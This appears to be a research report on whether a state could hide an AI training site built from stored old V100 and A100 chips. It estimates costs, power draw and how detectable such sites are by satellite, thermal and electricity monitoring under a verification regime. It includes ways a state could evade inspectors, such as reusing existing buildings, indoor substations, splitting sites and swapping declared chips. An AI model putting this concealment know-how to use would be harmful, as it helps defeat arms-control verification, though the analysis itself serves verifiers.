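US industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, 7.3% more than a year earlier, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Prices tend to be higher in summer, and the monthly figures in Protein Report's *Monthly U.S. industrial electricity price* average 8.8 cents for the twelve months to March 2026. 9 cents is therefore a reasonable price for the United States. ChinaTalk uses the same figure, and 6 cents for China.

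The A100 site would draw 28.8 MW more than the NVL72 site. Over the 8,760 hours in a year:

28.8 MW × 8,760 hours = 252 GWh

At 9 cents per kWh, that costs $22.7 million. The V100 site would use 365 GWh more than the NVL72 site, which would cost $32.8 million. At Chinese prices, these amounts would be $15 million and $22 million.

These bills are for servers running at their maximum rating all year. ChinaTalk assumes that chips used for training are busy about 80% of the time, which would cut the bills by up to a fifth. If the A100s drew as much power as those in Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, and the NVL72 racks drew 70% of their estimated maximum, the extra cost for the A100s would fall to about $17 million.

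Replacing the old fleet would cost far more than a year of this electricity. Patel and Nishball put the price of an NVL72 in August 2025 at $3.1 million for a large cloud company, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other equipment. ChinaTalk uses $2.6 million for the rack, while *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, by the investment firm Wing VC, gives about $5 million.

| Price per rack | 55 racks | Years for the savings to repay it, A100 | Years, V100 |
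|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6 million | $143 million | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| $3.1 million | $171 million | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| $3.9 million | $215 million | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| $5 million | $275 million | 12 | 8.4 |

(The savings are in electricity only, at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.)

ChinaTalk assumes that chips last three years, though it says many last much longer, and Wing VC assumes five. Within five years, the electricity saved would cover the price of new racks only if they were the cheapest ones and replaced V100s. A higher electricity price would not deter a government from using old chips either. Even at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity used by A100s would cost about $45 million a year, a small part of a state-run AI program's budget.

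### The cost of building the site

Commercial data centers cost about $10 million per megawatt to build in the United States and $6 million in China, according to ChinaTalk. The technology site Wccftech reports that Morgan Stanley assumed $660 million for a 100 MW site, or $6.6 million per megawatt. None of these figures includes the chips. The 28.8 MW of extra capacity for A100s would cost $173 million at the Chinese price and $288 million at the American price. The American figure is more than 55 new racks would cost, even at the highest estimated price.

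The next table adds up these costs over three years. It treats the old chips as free, because the state already owns them, and prices the NVL72 racks at $3.9 million each.

| Cost over three years ($ million) | Stored V100s | Stored A100s | New NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 215 |
| Construction, Chinese prices | 301 | 224 | 51 |
| Electricity, Chinese prices | 79 | 59 | 14 |
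| **Total, Chinese prices** | **380** | **283** | **280** |
| Construction, American prices | 502 | 373 | 86 |
| Electricity, American prices | 119 | 88 | 20 |
| **Total, American prices** | **621** | **462** | **321** |
| Total in an existing site, Chinese prices | 79 | 59 | 228 |
| Total in an existing site, American prices | 119 | 88 | 235 |

If the state has to build a site from nothing, using stored A100s saves no money at Chinese prices and costs more than using new NVL72 racks at American prices. V100s are more expensive still. The state would have been better off buying new racks, if it could get them undetected. At Chinese prices, the A100 and NVL72 totals are too close to rank confidently, since rack prices alone could move the NVL72 total by $60 million or more.

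If the state already has a suitable site, however, the old chips are much cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* also supports this conclusion. It puts the cost of owning a GB200 in July 2026 at $1.86 per chip per hour for a large cloud company. At that rate, 3,960 chips would cost about $65 million a year, compared with $29 million for all the electricity the A100 site would use.

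A state that owns old chips therefore has a strong incentive to put them somewhere with spare power, such as an underused factory with a large grid connection. This would save most of the construction cost and avoid applying for a new connection. The state might still need to install chillers and distribute the power to about a thousand racks, so the totals for an existing site are somewhat too low. Construction prices for a hidden site could also be quite different from commercial ones. The state could lower them by leaving out backup generators or raise them by building underground.

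The economic case for using old chips depends on the state having bought them years ago for some other use. Nvidia advertised its rack of five DGX A100s for $1 million. At that price, 3,963 servers would have cost about $790 million, several times the price of the NVL72 racks that match them today.

The penalty for using old Nvidia chips also depends on what new equipment the state could buy. Export controls have kept China from buying the GB200, and ChinaTalk describes Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as the best Chinese alternative. That system costs about $8 million, draws 600 kW and has nearly twice the peak performance of an NVL72. Reaching 10,000 H100e would take at least 28 of them, which would draw 17 MW of IT power and cost $224 million. An A100 fleet needs at most 1.5 times as much IT power as these systems, and a V100 fleet about twice as much. For a state limited to such hardware, the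 penalty is therefore much smaller than in the comparison with the NVL72.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing the assumptions affects the old site's size and its ratio to the modern site differently. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others at their original values.

| Assumption | A100 site | A100 relative to NVL72 | V100 site | V100 relative to NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
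| Original values | 37 MW | 4.4 | 50 MW | 5.9 |
| PUE of 1.3 at both sites | 33 MW | 3.6 | 45 MW | 4.8 |
| PUE of 1.6 at the old site, 1.1 at the new | 41 MW | 5.2 | 55 MW | 7.0 |
| Measured draw for old servers, NVL72 at 70% of maximum | 27 MW | 4.5 | 38 MW | 6.3 |
| Lowest measured draw for old servers, NVL72 at maximum | 21 MW | 2.4 | 38 MW | 4.4 |
| Modern chips at 41% utilization, A100s at 32%, V100s at 20% | 48 MW | 5.6 | 103 MW | 12 |
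| Modern chips at 24% utilization, old chips at 32% | 28 MW | 3.3 | 38 MW | 4.4 |
| 8-bit training on modern chips, 1.5 times as fast | 37 MW | 6.5 | 50 MW | 8.8 |
| 8-bit training on modern chips, twice as fast | 37 MW | 8.7 | 50 MW | 12 |

For V100s, the table uses the 330 watts per GPU measured for GPT-3. For A100s, the first of the two rows uses Selene's 590 watts, and the second uses the 450 watts of the servers that trained BLOOM.

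The ratio for A100s increases most if the modern site trains in 8-bit floating point, a format A100s lack. At Nvidia's stated peak for dense 8-bit math, 28 GB200 racks would replace the original 55. The gain is smaller in real training runs. When Patel and Nishball trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, utilization was about 54% with 16-bit numbers and 43% with 8-bit ones. Because the 8-bit peak is twice as high, 8-bit training was 1.6 times as fast. With that speedup, the modern site would draw 5.4 MW and the A100 site would need about 7 times as much.

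Utilization matters just as much for V100s. If their utilization were no better than in 2020, the state would need 162,000 of them and over 100 MW to match modern chips running at 41% utilization. With today's software, a capable team could probably reduce the V100 site's power draw back towards 50 MW, which would save more power than any plausible change to the cooling.

Memory speed could narrow the gap between old and new chips. ChinaTalk assumes that a chip in training does about 200 FLOP for each byte it fetches from memory. At that rate, a GB200, which can fetch 8 trillion bytes a second, could use at most 64% of its 16-bit peak. V100s and A100s, at their commonly quoted memory speeds, could use almost all of theirs. If each chip ran at this limit, the A100 site would need 2.8 times as much power as the modern one, and the V100 site 3.7 times. Chips also lose time in other ways, such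 as waiting for data from other chips, so actual utilization is below these limits and the ratios are better treated as a low case.

PUE makes less difference than the other assumptions. Many planners would use 1.4 for an older hall and 1.15 for a newer one. With those values, the A100 site would draw 36 MW, the V100 site 48 MW and the NVL72 site 8 MW, almost the same as before.

The servers' actual draw matters most to an inspector looking for an A100 site, because it could lower the site's demand from 37 MW to 27 or even 21 MW. The transformers and chillers might still be large enough for 37 MW if the builders planned for the servers' maximum ratings. A state that tested its servers first could install less capacity.

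## What satellite images reveal at different site sizes

A site that matched the compute of 10,000 H100s would draw about 37 MW with A100s or 50 MW with V100s at its servers' maximum ratings. Someone looking at the right spot in satellite images could probably recognize an ordinary data center of that size. Finding the spot is harder, and the images give only a rough idea of the site's power and very little information about its compute.

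### One test of automatic recognition

The claim that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW rests on a single open study. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published an image classifier, a program that detects whether a satellite image shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

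Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, because a classifier that normally recognized half of them would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to succeed anywhere in that range. A fleet of old chips with the computing power of 1,000 H100s would fall within it, drawing 4 or 5 MW.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites it covers. If there were only ten, a classifier that normally missed one site in ten would still have a 35% chance of recognizing them all. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which a verifier would need to know before searching a large area. In a region with a million buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would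 produce a thousand false alarms for analysts to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the study as proof that detection is possible at 10 MW, and they leave open whether more effort could find smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may have better images and methods than those used in open research. But the 10 MW figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. They think a state could hide even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

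### Cooling equipment at 10, 1 and 0.1 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the classifier's results to the equipment outside a data center, which is more ordinary at smaller sites. They compare this equipment with a government survey of US commercial buildings.

| Heat load | Size of the site | Cooling equipment outside | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | About 2,000 m² | Cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
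| 1 MW | A small or mid-size commercial building | Air-cooled chillers, on the roof or on the ground | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container | Condensers for two to six air conditioners | Packaged air conditioners: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

At 10 MW, the equipment looks too big for the building. Cooling towers are mostly found at very large buildings, so a row of them beside a 2,000-square-meter building is unusual. At 1 MW, the chillers are long boxes like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the site looks the same from outside as a shop or a small office.

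The percentages support this argument less than they seem to. Most commercial buildings are far smaller than 18,500 square meters, so 3% of them is a large number, 30,000 in every million. Central chillers are also found in only 3% of buildings, yet Koopmanschap and Barten consider them unremarkable. The survey also leaves out factories, many of which have cooling towers. A 10 MW site must therefore stand out because of the size of its equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tall arrays of towers standing on the ground, unlike the small packages on some commercial roofs.

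However, even a fairly powerful site may not need a whole array of cooling towers. Each tower at Google's data center in Omaha can remove about 30 MW of heat, so one that size would be roughly enough for the A100 fleet. Air-cooled chillers would be easier to spot. At 300 tons each, the A100 fleet would need about 24 and the V100 fleet 33, compared with 7 for a site with the same compute in NVL72 racks. A hospital might have 7 chillers, but 33 would be unusual beside most buildings.

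### Searching without an address

Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI data centers, first learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases, and then uses satellite images to locate them. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They zoomed in on the new buildings there and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

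To tell a data center from a warehouse or factory, analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A state hiding a site could leave out the generators. It could also put the substation indoors, which Epoch AI notes is already common in China. The cooling equipment would then be the main clue.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more skeptical than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding sites this way. It concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that even these may look too generic for an analyst to identify without already knowing their location. Smaller ones may occupy existing buildings that show none of the usual signs. It also calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", which seems to conflict with a classifier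 that reliably finds everything above 10 MW. Both could be right if the classifier can recognize a data center in an image of the right place but nobody has yet shown that it can search a whole country.

Satellite images are much better for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the previous day confirmed this, although its pixels were ten meters wide. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

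A state with old chips might house them in an existing building to save a lot of money, which would leave analysts no construction site to watch. The only visible change might then be new chillers, and an analyst who did not already suspect the building would have little reason to compare old and new images of it.

Buying enough imagery to search a whole country for chillers would also be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists gives commercial prices of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so a single set of images would cost at least $144 million. The real cost would be higher because an analyst needs pixels smaller than 30 centimeters to see the fans on an air-cooled chiller clearly. A government with its own satellites could avoid most of this expense, and any searcher could skip areas without roads or power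 lines. Clouds would delay the work in some regions.

### What Epoch AI's coverage shows

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. *AI data centers* reports 44% from 86 sites in September 2026, and by November Epoch AI estimated 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. On average, the first 13 sites each held more than 1% of the world's compute and the next 73 each added about 0.4 percentage points, so covering the rest will probably take many more sites.

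Most of the missing compute is probably in places that Epoch AI has not yet studied or does not try to cover, so the 45% figure is not the chance of finding a hidden site. With some exceptions, Epoch AI includes only data centers that began operating in 2024 or later, which rules out most halls from the V100 and A100 years. It also gives priority to large sites. The 96 data centers it now lists have an average IT power of 157 MW, several times what either old fleet would need.

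The chance of discovering a secret site could be far lower than 45%, because its owner would issue no announcements and file no public permits. But the database shows that researchers with commercial images and public documents can account for nearly half of the world's AI compute, which would leave a verifier with fewer places to investigate by other means.

### Estimating power from fans and chillers

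Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment, since the equipment has to remove nearly all the heat that the servers produce. Epoch AI compiled the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Its researchers measure these features in an image and apply two formulas:

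IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the units also have to remove.

Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for the seven towers at Omaha. A permit for the building lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons (about 547,000 liters) a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

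Other estimates are less certain. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat under different operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates where it could compare them, and it expects four out of five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. But it had fitted the model to some of the same data, so errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger.

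The A100 fleet has an IT power of about 26 MW. An estimate off by up to a factor of 1.4 would fall between 18 and 36 MW, and one off by up to a factor of two would fall between 13 and 52 MW.

Misidentified equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model estimated that a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the size of the building. The supposed towers turned out to be air-cooled condensers. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which has both towers and chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with an expected capacity of 300 megawatts.

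The size of a substation in satellite images can help check estimates of a site's power capacity. The local utility had published the capacities of two substations at Colossus, 8 MW and 150 MW. A third was about the same size as the larger one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's announcement. This method works best where a utility has published figures for similar equipment nearby.

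Both methods measure capacity, which can be well above actual consumption. An image shows how many fans a cooling unit has but not how fast they turn. Epoch AI says the data centers it covers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. The difference between capacity and consumption could be especially large at an A100 site whose builders sized the chillers for the servers' maximum ratings.

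The cooling model does not work for some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside even though one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power. The design would suit old servers better than new ones, because a rack of V100s or A100s usually gives off a fraction of the heat of an NVL72. A state could copy it for its old chips, but would still have to remove more heat in total than if it used new chips for the same compute.

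Aircraft and drones can photograph such a building from the side and in much finer detail. In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight over Colossus showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI's permits allowed only 15. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could have provided the same count. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aerial photographs are less useful against a state that controls its own airspace, because it can refuse permission to fly.

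### Thermal images

Ordinary satellite photographs record reflected sunlight, while thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces give off, so they can show whether a building's cooling equipment is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released one of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows cooling systems and substations operating, at a resolution of 3.5 meters per pixel. SatVu launched another satellite with this resolution, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and DataCentreNews UK reports that the company plans a group of satellites that could image a place up to 20 times a day.

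Unlike ordinary photographs, thermal images work at night and may reveal when a completed building starts operating. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises the second use to investors. The company also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light.

The resolution is too coarse to count most fans. Even the 5.5-meter fans at Omaha would cover only a few pixels each, and a 12-meter container would be three or four pixels long. The Rockdale image is also an easy case because the mine is one of the largest in the United States and its location is public, so the image doesn't show how small an unknown site SatVu could find. The Federation of American Scientists leaves the use of thermal images on data centers to future research.

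Old chips would make a site's heat signature larger but not necessarily brighter. At the power and floor area estimated for 10,000 H100e, the A100 site would release about 5 kW per square meter and the V100 site 3.6 kW, compared with 7.4 kW for the NVL72 site. Each site's brightness would depend mainly on the temperature of its outdoor surfaces. Cooling towers, for example, lose most of their heat through evaporation and can stay fairly cool.

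A bitcoin mine and an AI data center that draw the same power release the same amount of heat, so an analyst would need evidence other than heat to tell them apart.

### Why power does not reveal compute

Images of a finished building do not show which chips are inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking compute because they reveal so little about the number and type of chips or the power they draw. The Federation accepts that imagery cannot show the chips, but maintains that it can support broad estimates of a site's capacity.

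To estimate a site's compute from its power, Epoch AI has to infer the chip type from other information. When it has no direct evidence, it looks at which chips the owner was buying shortly before the site opened. For a Microsoft data center that was operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes B200s. Sometimes it can use the owner's public statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a database entry that bases its estimate of 110,000 working GB200s on the state of a site's turbines and "earlier tweets from Elon Musk".

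The opening date of a hidden site full of old chips would be misleading. Even among known sites, the same power can supply very different amounts of compute. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates for three American data centers and one in Inner Mongolia, the last from its *Huawei Horinger*. For the two old fleets, the table adds 14% to the servers' rated power for networking and other equipment, as Epoch AI does.

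| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Matched fleet | A100 | 29 | 10,000 | 340 |
| Matched fleet | V100 | 39 | 10,000 | 250 |

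(Epoch AI counts H100e by 8-bit speed. For H100s and GB200s, this gives about the same result as 16-bit speed.)

Horinger has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its compute. An analyst who knew its power and assumed its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would estimate about 200,000 H100e, 2.5 times the actual number. Epoch AI avoided this error because it knew that Huawei owned the chips and which chip models were available to Huawei.

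The error would be larger for old Nvidia chips. Suppose a site with A100s draws 37 MW, and a verifier estimates its power correctly but assumes that it contains NVL72 racks in an efficient hall. The verifier would credit the site with about 44,000 H100e instead of 10,000, which is about four times too many. For a 50 MW site with V100s, the estimate would be about 59,000 H100e instead of 10,000, or about six times too many.

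Estimating IT power directly from the cooling equipment would reduce these errors slightly, to 3.6 and 4.8 times, because the verifier would no longer assume too low a PUE. If the power estimate were also wrong by up to 1.4 times in either direction, the compute estimate for the A100 site could be 2.6 to 5 times too high.

Such an error could mislead an investigation. A site with 44,000 H100e could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a week at 40% utilization, while the real A100 site would need a month. The verifier might think the state had already finished a forbidden model when there was still time to stop it. It might also search sales records for about 17,000 missing GB200s instead of the 31,700 A100s that had actually disappeared.

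Assuming modern chips is still sensible for a verifier estimating the most compute a site could hold. Assuming old ones could be dangerous, because a state could declare a 37 MW hall of A100s and secretly replace them with current chips. The hall could then hold about four times the declared compute with little or no change in its power or cooling load.

Images taken during construction can sometimes help to show whether a site holds old or new chips. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts could estimate the number of rack rows from a building's foundations before the roof goes on. Dividing the site's IT power by the number of racks would then give a clue to the chips' age, because the A100 fleet in ordinary servers draws about 18 kW per rack and the NVL72 fleet 58 kW, counting the racks for networks and storage. This would not work for a building that was already standing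 when the state moved its chips in, and a state could make an old fleet look new by packing its A100s into dense liquid-cooled cabinets.

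## Electricity use, and whether a larger site is more likely to be found

Electricity records are the other main way to look for a hidden site from a distance. A fleet of A100s with the compute of 10,000 H100s would draw about 37 MW, compared with less than 9 MW for NVL72 racks with the same compute. The larger load is easier to notice, but many ordinary sites draw as much power just as steadily, so a verifier would still have to work out what is drawing the power.

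### Ordinary sites with the same load

In a utility's records, a training site would appear as a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, so looking for flat loads narrows the search. But Koopmanschap and Barten list many other places with flat loads, including ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants.

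Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were larger than 10 MW (70% confidence interval). They thought this was probably too low, because they lacked data on Chinese sites and on data centers that companies run for themselves. The estimate also predates most of the current boom in AI data center construction. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines average 75 MW, about twice what the A100 site would draw.

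A larger site has fewer look-alikes, but their number falls more slowly than the site's power rises. Pilz and Heim also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers were larger than 0.1 MW. Between the middles of their two ranges, a hundredfold increase in size reduces the count by a factor of about 26. If the same pattern holds at somewhat larger sizes, about 740 data centers are at least as large as the NVL72 site, 260 are at least as large as the A100 site and 210 are at least as large as the V100 site. Using A100s would therefore multiply the site's power by 4.4 but cut the number of similar data centers by only 2.8. (The ends of the two ranges give factors from about 2 to 4.)

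Whether 260 sites is a manageable number depends on how many inspections an agreement allows. In the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, the two sides argued over whether to allow three or seven a year. If a third of these data centers were in the inspected state, then at seven inspections a year it would take 12 years to visit all those as large as the A100 site, and 35 years for those as large as the NVL72 site. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors broad access, and suggest that they might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data center. With that much access, inspectors could visit either group of sites fairly quickly, and the size of the hidden site would matter less.

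The verifier also has to obtain the records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this requires cooperation from utilities, which a cheating state may control, and that the records omit any power a site generates for itself. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, because electricity data is usually less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share.

### Disagreement over power-based detection

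Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity use will reveal secret data centers. They estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and consider that too little to be a useful signal. They add that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the power needed for the same compute would fall from 6 MW to 2.3 MW in two years and to 0.9 MW in four. Most sites on a list of large data centers would also be irrelevant, since more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI in 2024.

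A stock of old chips does not become more efficient as new chips improve, so the point about efficiency does not apply to a cheating state that relies on one. A site with 5,000 H100e would draw about 4 MW with NVL72 racks, 9 MW with H100s, 19 MW with A100s and 25 MW with V100s. A state that chose A100s would need about twice as much power as one with the H100s that Scher and Thiergart had in mind, however efficient the newest chips became.

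Tracking the chips themselves, the alternative that Scher and Thiergart prefer, also works less well for old chips. The sales records that Scher and colleagues propose to use cover only the previous few years, which would leave out most V100s. Electricity use is therefore a more useful clue for old chips than for new ones.

Better algorithms reduce the size of the site needed to train a given model. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. A model that would need the 37 MW A100 site today would need about 4 MW of A100s two years later. At that rate, 16 months of progress would offset the A100's extra power use compared with modern chips, and 19 months would offset the V100's. Modern sites would shrink too, so old chips would still use more power than modern ones, but a verifier looking for one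 dangerous capability would have to find a smaller site each year. This is one reason the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

The same draft rates electricity monitoring as "very useful" for checking on other countries when clusters have 10,000 H100e or more, and gives it no rating for smaller clusters. It rates satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful at 10,000 H100e or more and somewhat useful at 1,000 H100e. These ratings are judgments rather than test results. They are stated in units of compute, although electricity monitoring detects power use and satellites detect physical size.

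A site at the 10,000 H100e line would draw about 18 MW if it used H100s. The next table shows how much compute other equipment would provide at the same power.

| Equipment | Compute at which a site draws 18 MW (H100e) |
|---|---|
| V100 | 3,700 |
| A100 | 5,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 21,600 |

If electricity monitoring is very useful from about 18 MW upwards, it should work on A100 fleets with half the computing power the draft states, but fail on NVL72 fleets with up to twice the draft's figure.

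Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about sites that a state is trying to hide. If nobody conceals the site, they rate electricity monitoring as effective at 100,000 H100e and partly effective at 10,000. With active concealment, those ratings fall to partly effective and ineffective. They conclude that verifiers cannot rule out hidden sites between those two sizes, though they think a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide.

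They assume about 1 kW per H100e, so by their measure the A100 fleet draws as much power as roughly 37,000 H100e and the V100 fleet as much as 50,000. Both are well inside the range they cannot rule out. An A100 site would reach 100 MW, the top of that range, only at about 27,000 H100e of compute. On this view, the extra power that old chips use makes a site of 10,000 H100e harder to hide, but a verifier still could not assume that no such site exists.

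The two groups therefore disagree most about concealed sites that draw between 10 and 20 MW. Scher and colleagues expect electricity monitoring to help find such a site, while Koopmanschap and Barten do not. Nobody has published a test that would settle the disagreement. The A100 and V100 fleets draw more than 20 MW, where the two groups disagree less, and an NVL72 site of equal compute draws just under 10 MW.

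### A new building

The extra power matters most if a state builds a new site on its own land for the hidden fleet, because there is more construction to notice. If the site draws power from the grid, the utility's records will show a new load and when it began, and the verifier can ask what it is for.

The argument is strongest for a limited range of fleet sizes. Suppose sites start to become easy to find at 10 MW, as the one open test with satellite images suggests. An A100 site passes 10 MW at about 2,700 H100e, and an NVL72 site at about 11,700 H100e. Between those sizes, using A100s instead of NVL72s would put the site above 10 MW. For smaller or larger fleets, the choice of chip wouldn't change whether the site exceeds 10 MW.

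In reality there is no sharp cutoff, so the extra power would also make some difference outside this range. For example, going from 40 MW to 170 MW would leave fewer places where the site could get its electricity. But if a verifier was already likely to find the 40 MW site, the increase would add little to the chance of detection.

A state is unlikely to put old chips in a new building if it has other options, because the extra construction would use up what it saves by not buying new racks. The larger footprint would therefore help a verifier most when a state constructs a new building, which is the option it has the strongest financial reason to avoid. A state with no access to modern chips might have to build anyway, and the larger site would then be a real handicap in avoiding detection.

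### A data center already known as civilian

A state might instead put its old chips in a publicly known data center that is believed to do ordinary commercial work. Satellite images would show a data center where the verifier expected one. If the old chips drew as much power as the servers they replaced, the utility's records would show no change.

The penalty would still limit the state's choice of sites. The A100 fleet would need an existing data center with 37 MW to spare, and far fewer have that much than have the 9 MW needed for the NVL72 racks. In a 100 MW data center, the A100s would use more than a third of the power, compared with less than a tenth for the NVL72 racks. The operator would have to turn away more customers to make room for the A100s, and more of the staff would probably know about them. Employees or business records might therefore reveal the project, even though the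 building's size and total power would not.

A verifier would need a more detailed power measurement than a monthly bill to tell training from ordinary work. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether a meter could detect this pattern, using a model in which a data center's power draw oscillates about once a second and falls by roughly 30% while the chips exchange results.

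At maximum rated power, a 30% drop would reduce the A100 fleet's IT power by nearly 8 MW and the NVL72 fleet's by about 2 MW. The A100 fleet's swings should therefore be easier to distinguish from the power use of many other customers in a large data center. The difference between the fleets' swings may be smaller than this, because GPUs account for less of the power in a DGX A100 than in an NVL72, and the other components' power use may not rise and fall with the GPUs'. Measuring these swings might also distinguish a training site from a cryptocurrency mine, whose machines do not have to wait for one another.

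The evidence for the method is still limited. The study tested detection on synthetic data because measurements from whole data centers are proprietary. The power model's developers found that its output looked similar to public traces, but they could not test it quantitatively. Operators may also smooth out a site's power draw simply because rapid swings are a problem for the grid, so a smooth load doesn't prove that no training is taking place.

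An inspection would be more reliable, because inspectors can check which chips a known data center contains, whatever its power draw looks like from outside. But a state may object to inspections of data centers that handle government secrets, and Scher and Thiergart count hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centers. For this kind of site, the A100's larger footprint is of little help to a verifier who can't install meters or send people inside.

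### Several smaller sites

A state could also divide the fleet so that no single site stands out. Advances in distributed training, in which separate data centers train one model together, make this increasingly practical. Keeping every site at about 10 MW or less would require four sites for the A100 fleet, five for the V100 fleet and one for the NVL72 fleet.

Suppose a verifier has the same probability *p* of finding each site. The probability of missing one site is 1 − *p*. If the discoveries are independent, the probability of missing all *n* sites is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

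probability of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For four A100 sites and a *p* of 10%, the chance that at least one is found is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. No published study gives a value for *p*, so the table shows several.

| Chance of finding each site | One NVL72 site | Four A100 sites | Five V100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 41% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 83% |
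| 50% | 50% | 94% | 97% |

The chance of discovery rises almost in proportion to the number of sites when *p* is small. The number of sites matters less when *p* is large, because the verifier would probably find the modern site anyway. Training across several sites is also less efficient. If it took 30% more chips, the state would need five A100 sites or seven V100 sites, and the chance of discovery at a *p* of 10% would rise to 41% for the A100 sites and 52% for the V100 sites.

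By the same formula, dividing the A100 fleet would help the state only if the verifier had more than a 34% chance of finding it as a single 37 MW site. Below 34%, one large site would be safer.

The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because a state would probably use the same kind of building and the same precautions at every site. Precautions that hid one site from the verifier would probably hide the others too. In the extreme case, the verifier would find all four A100 sites or none, and the chance of finding any would be 10% instead of 34%.

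A less extreme example gives a result in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the verifier's methods work on this type of site at all, and that when they work they find each site half the time. The chance for any one site is still 10%. But the chance of finding at least one of four is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5^4) = 19%

The chance of being found is also 19% for five V100 sites. In this example, the old fleets are about twice as likely to be found as the modern one, although they use four or five times as many sites. Even if the state used a hundred sites, the chance could not exceed 20%. A second method of detection would help a verifier in this position more than the state having to use more sites.

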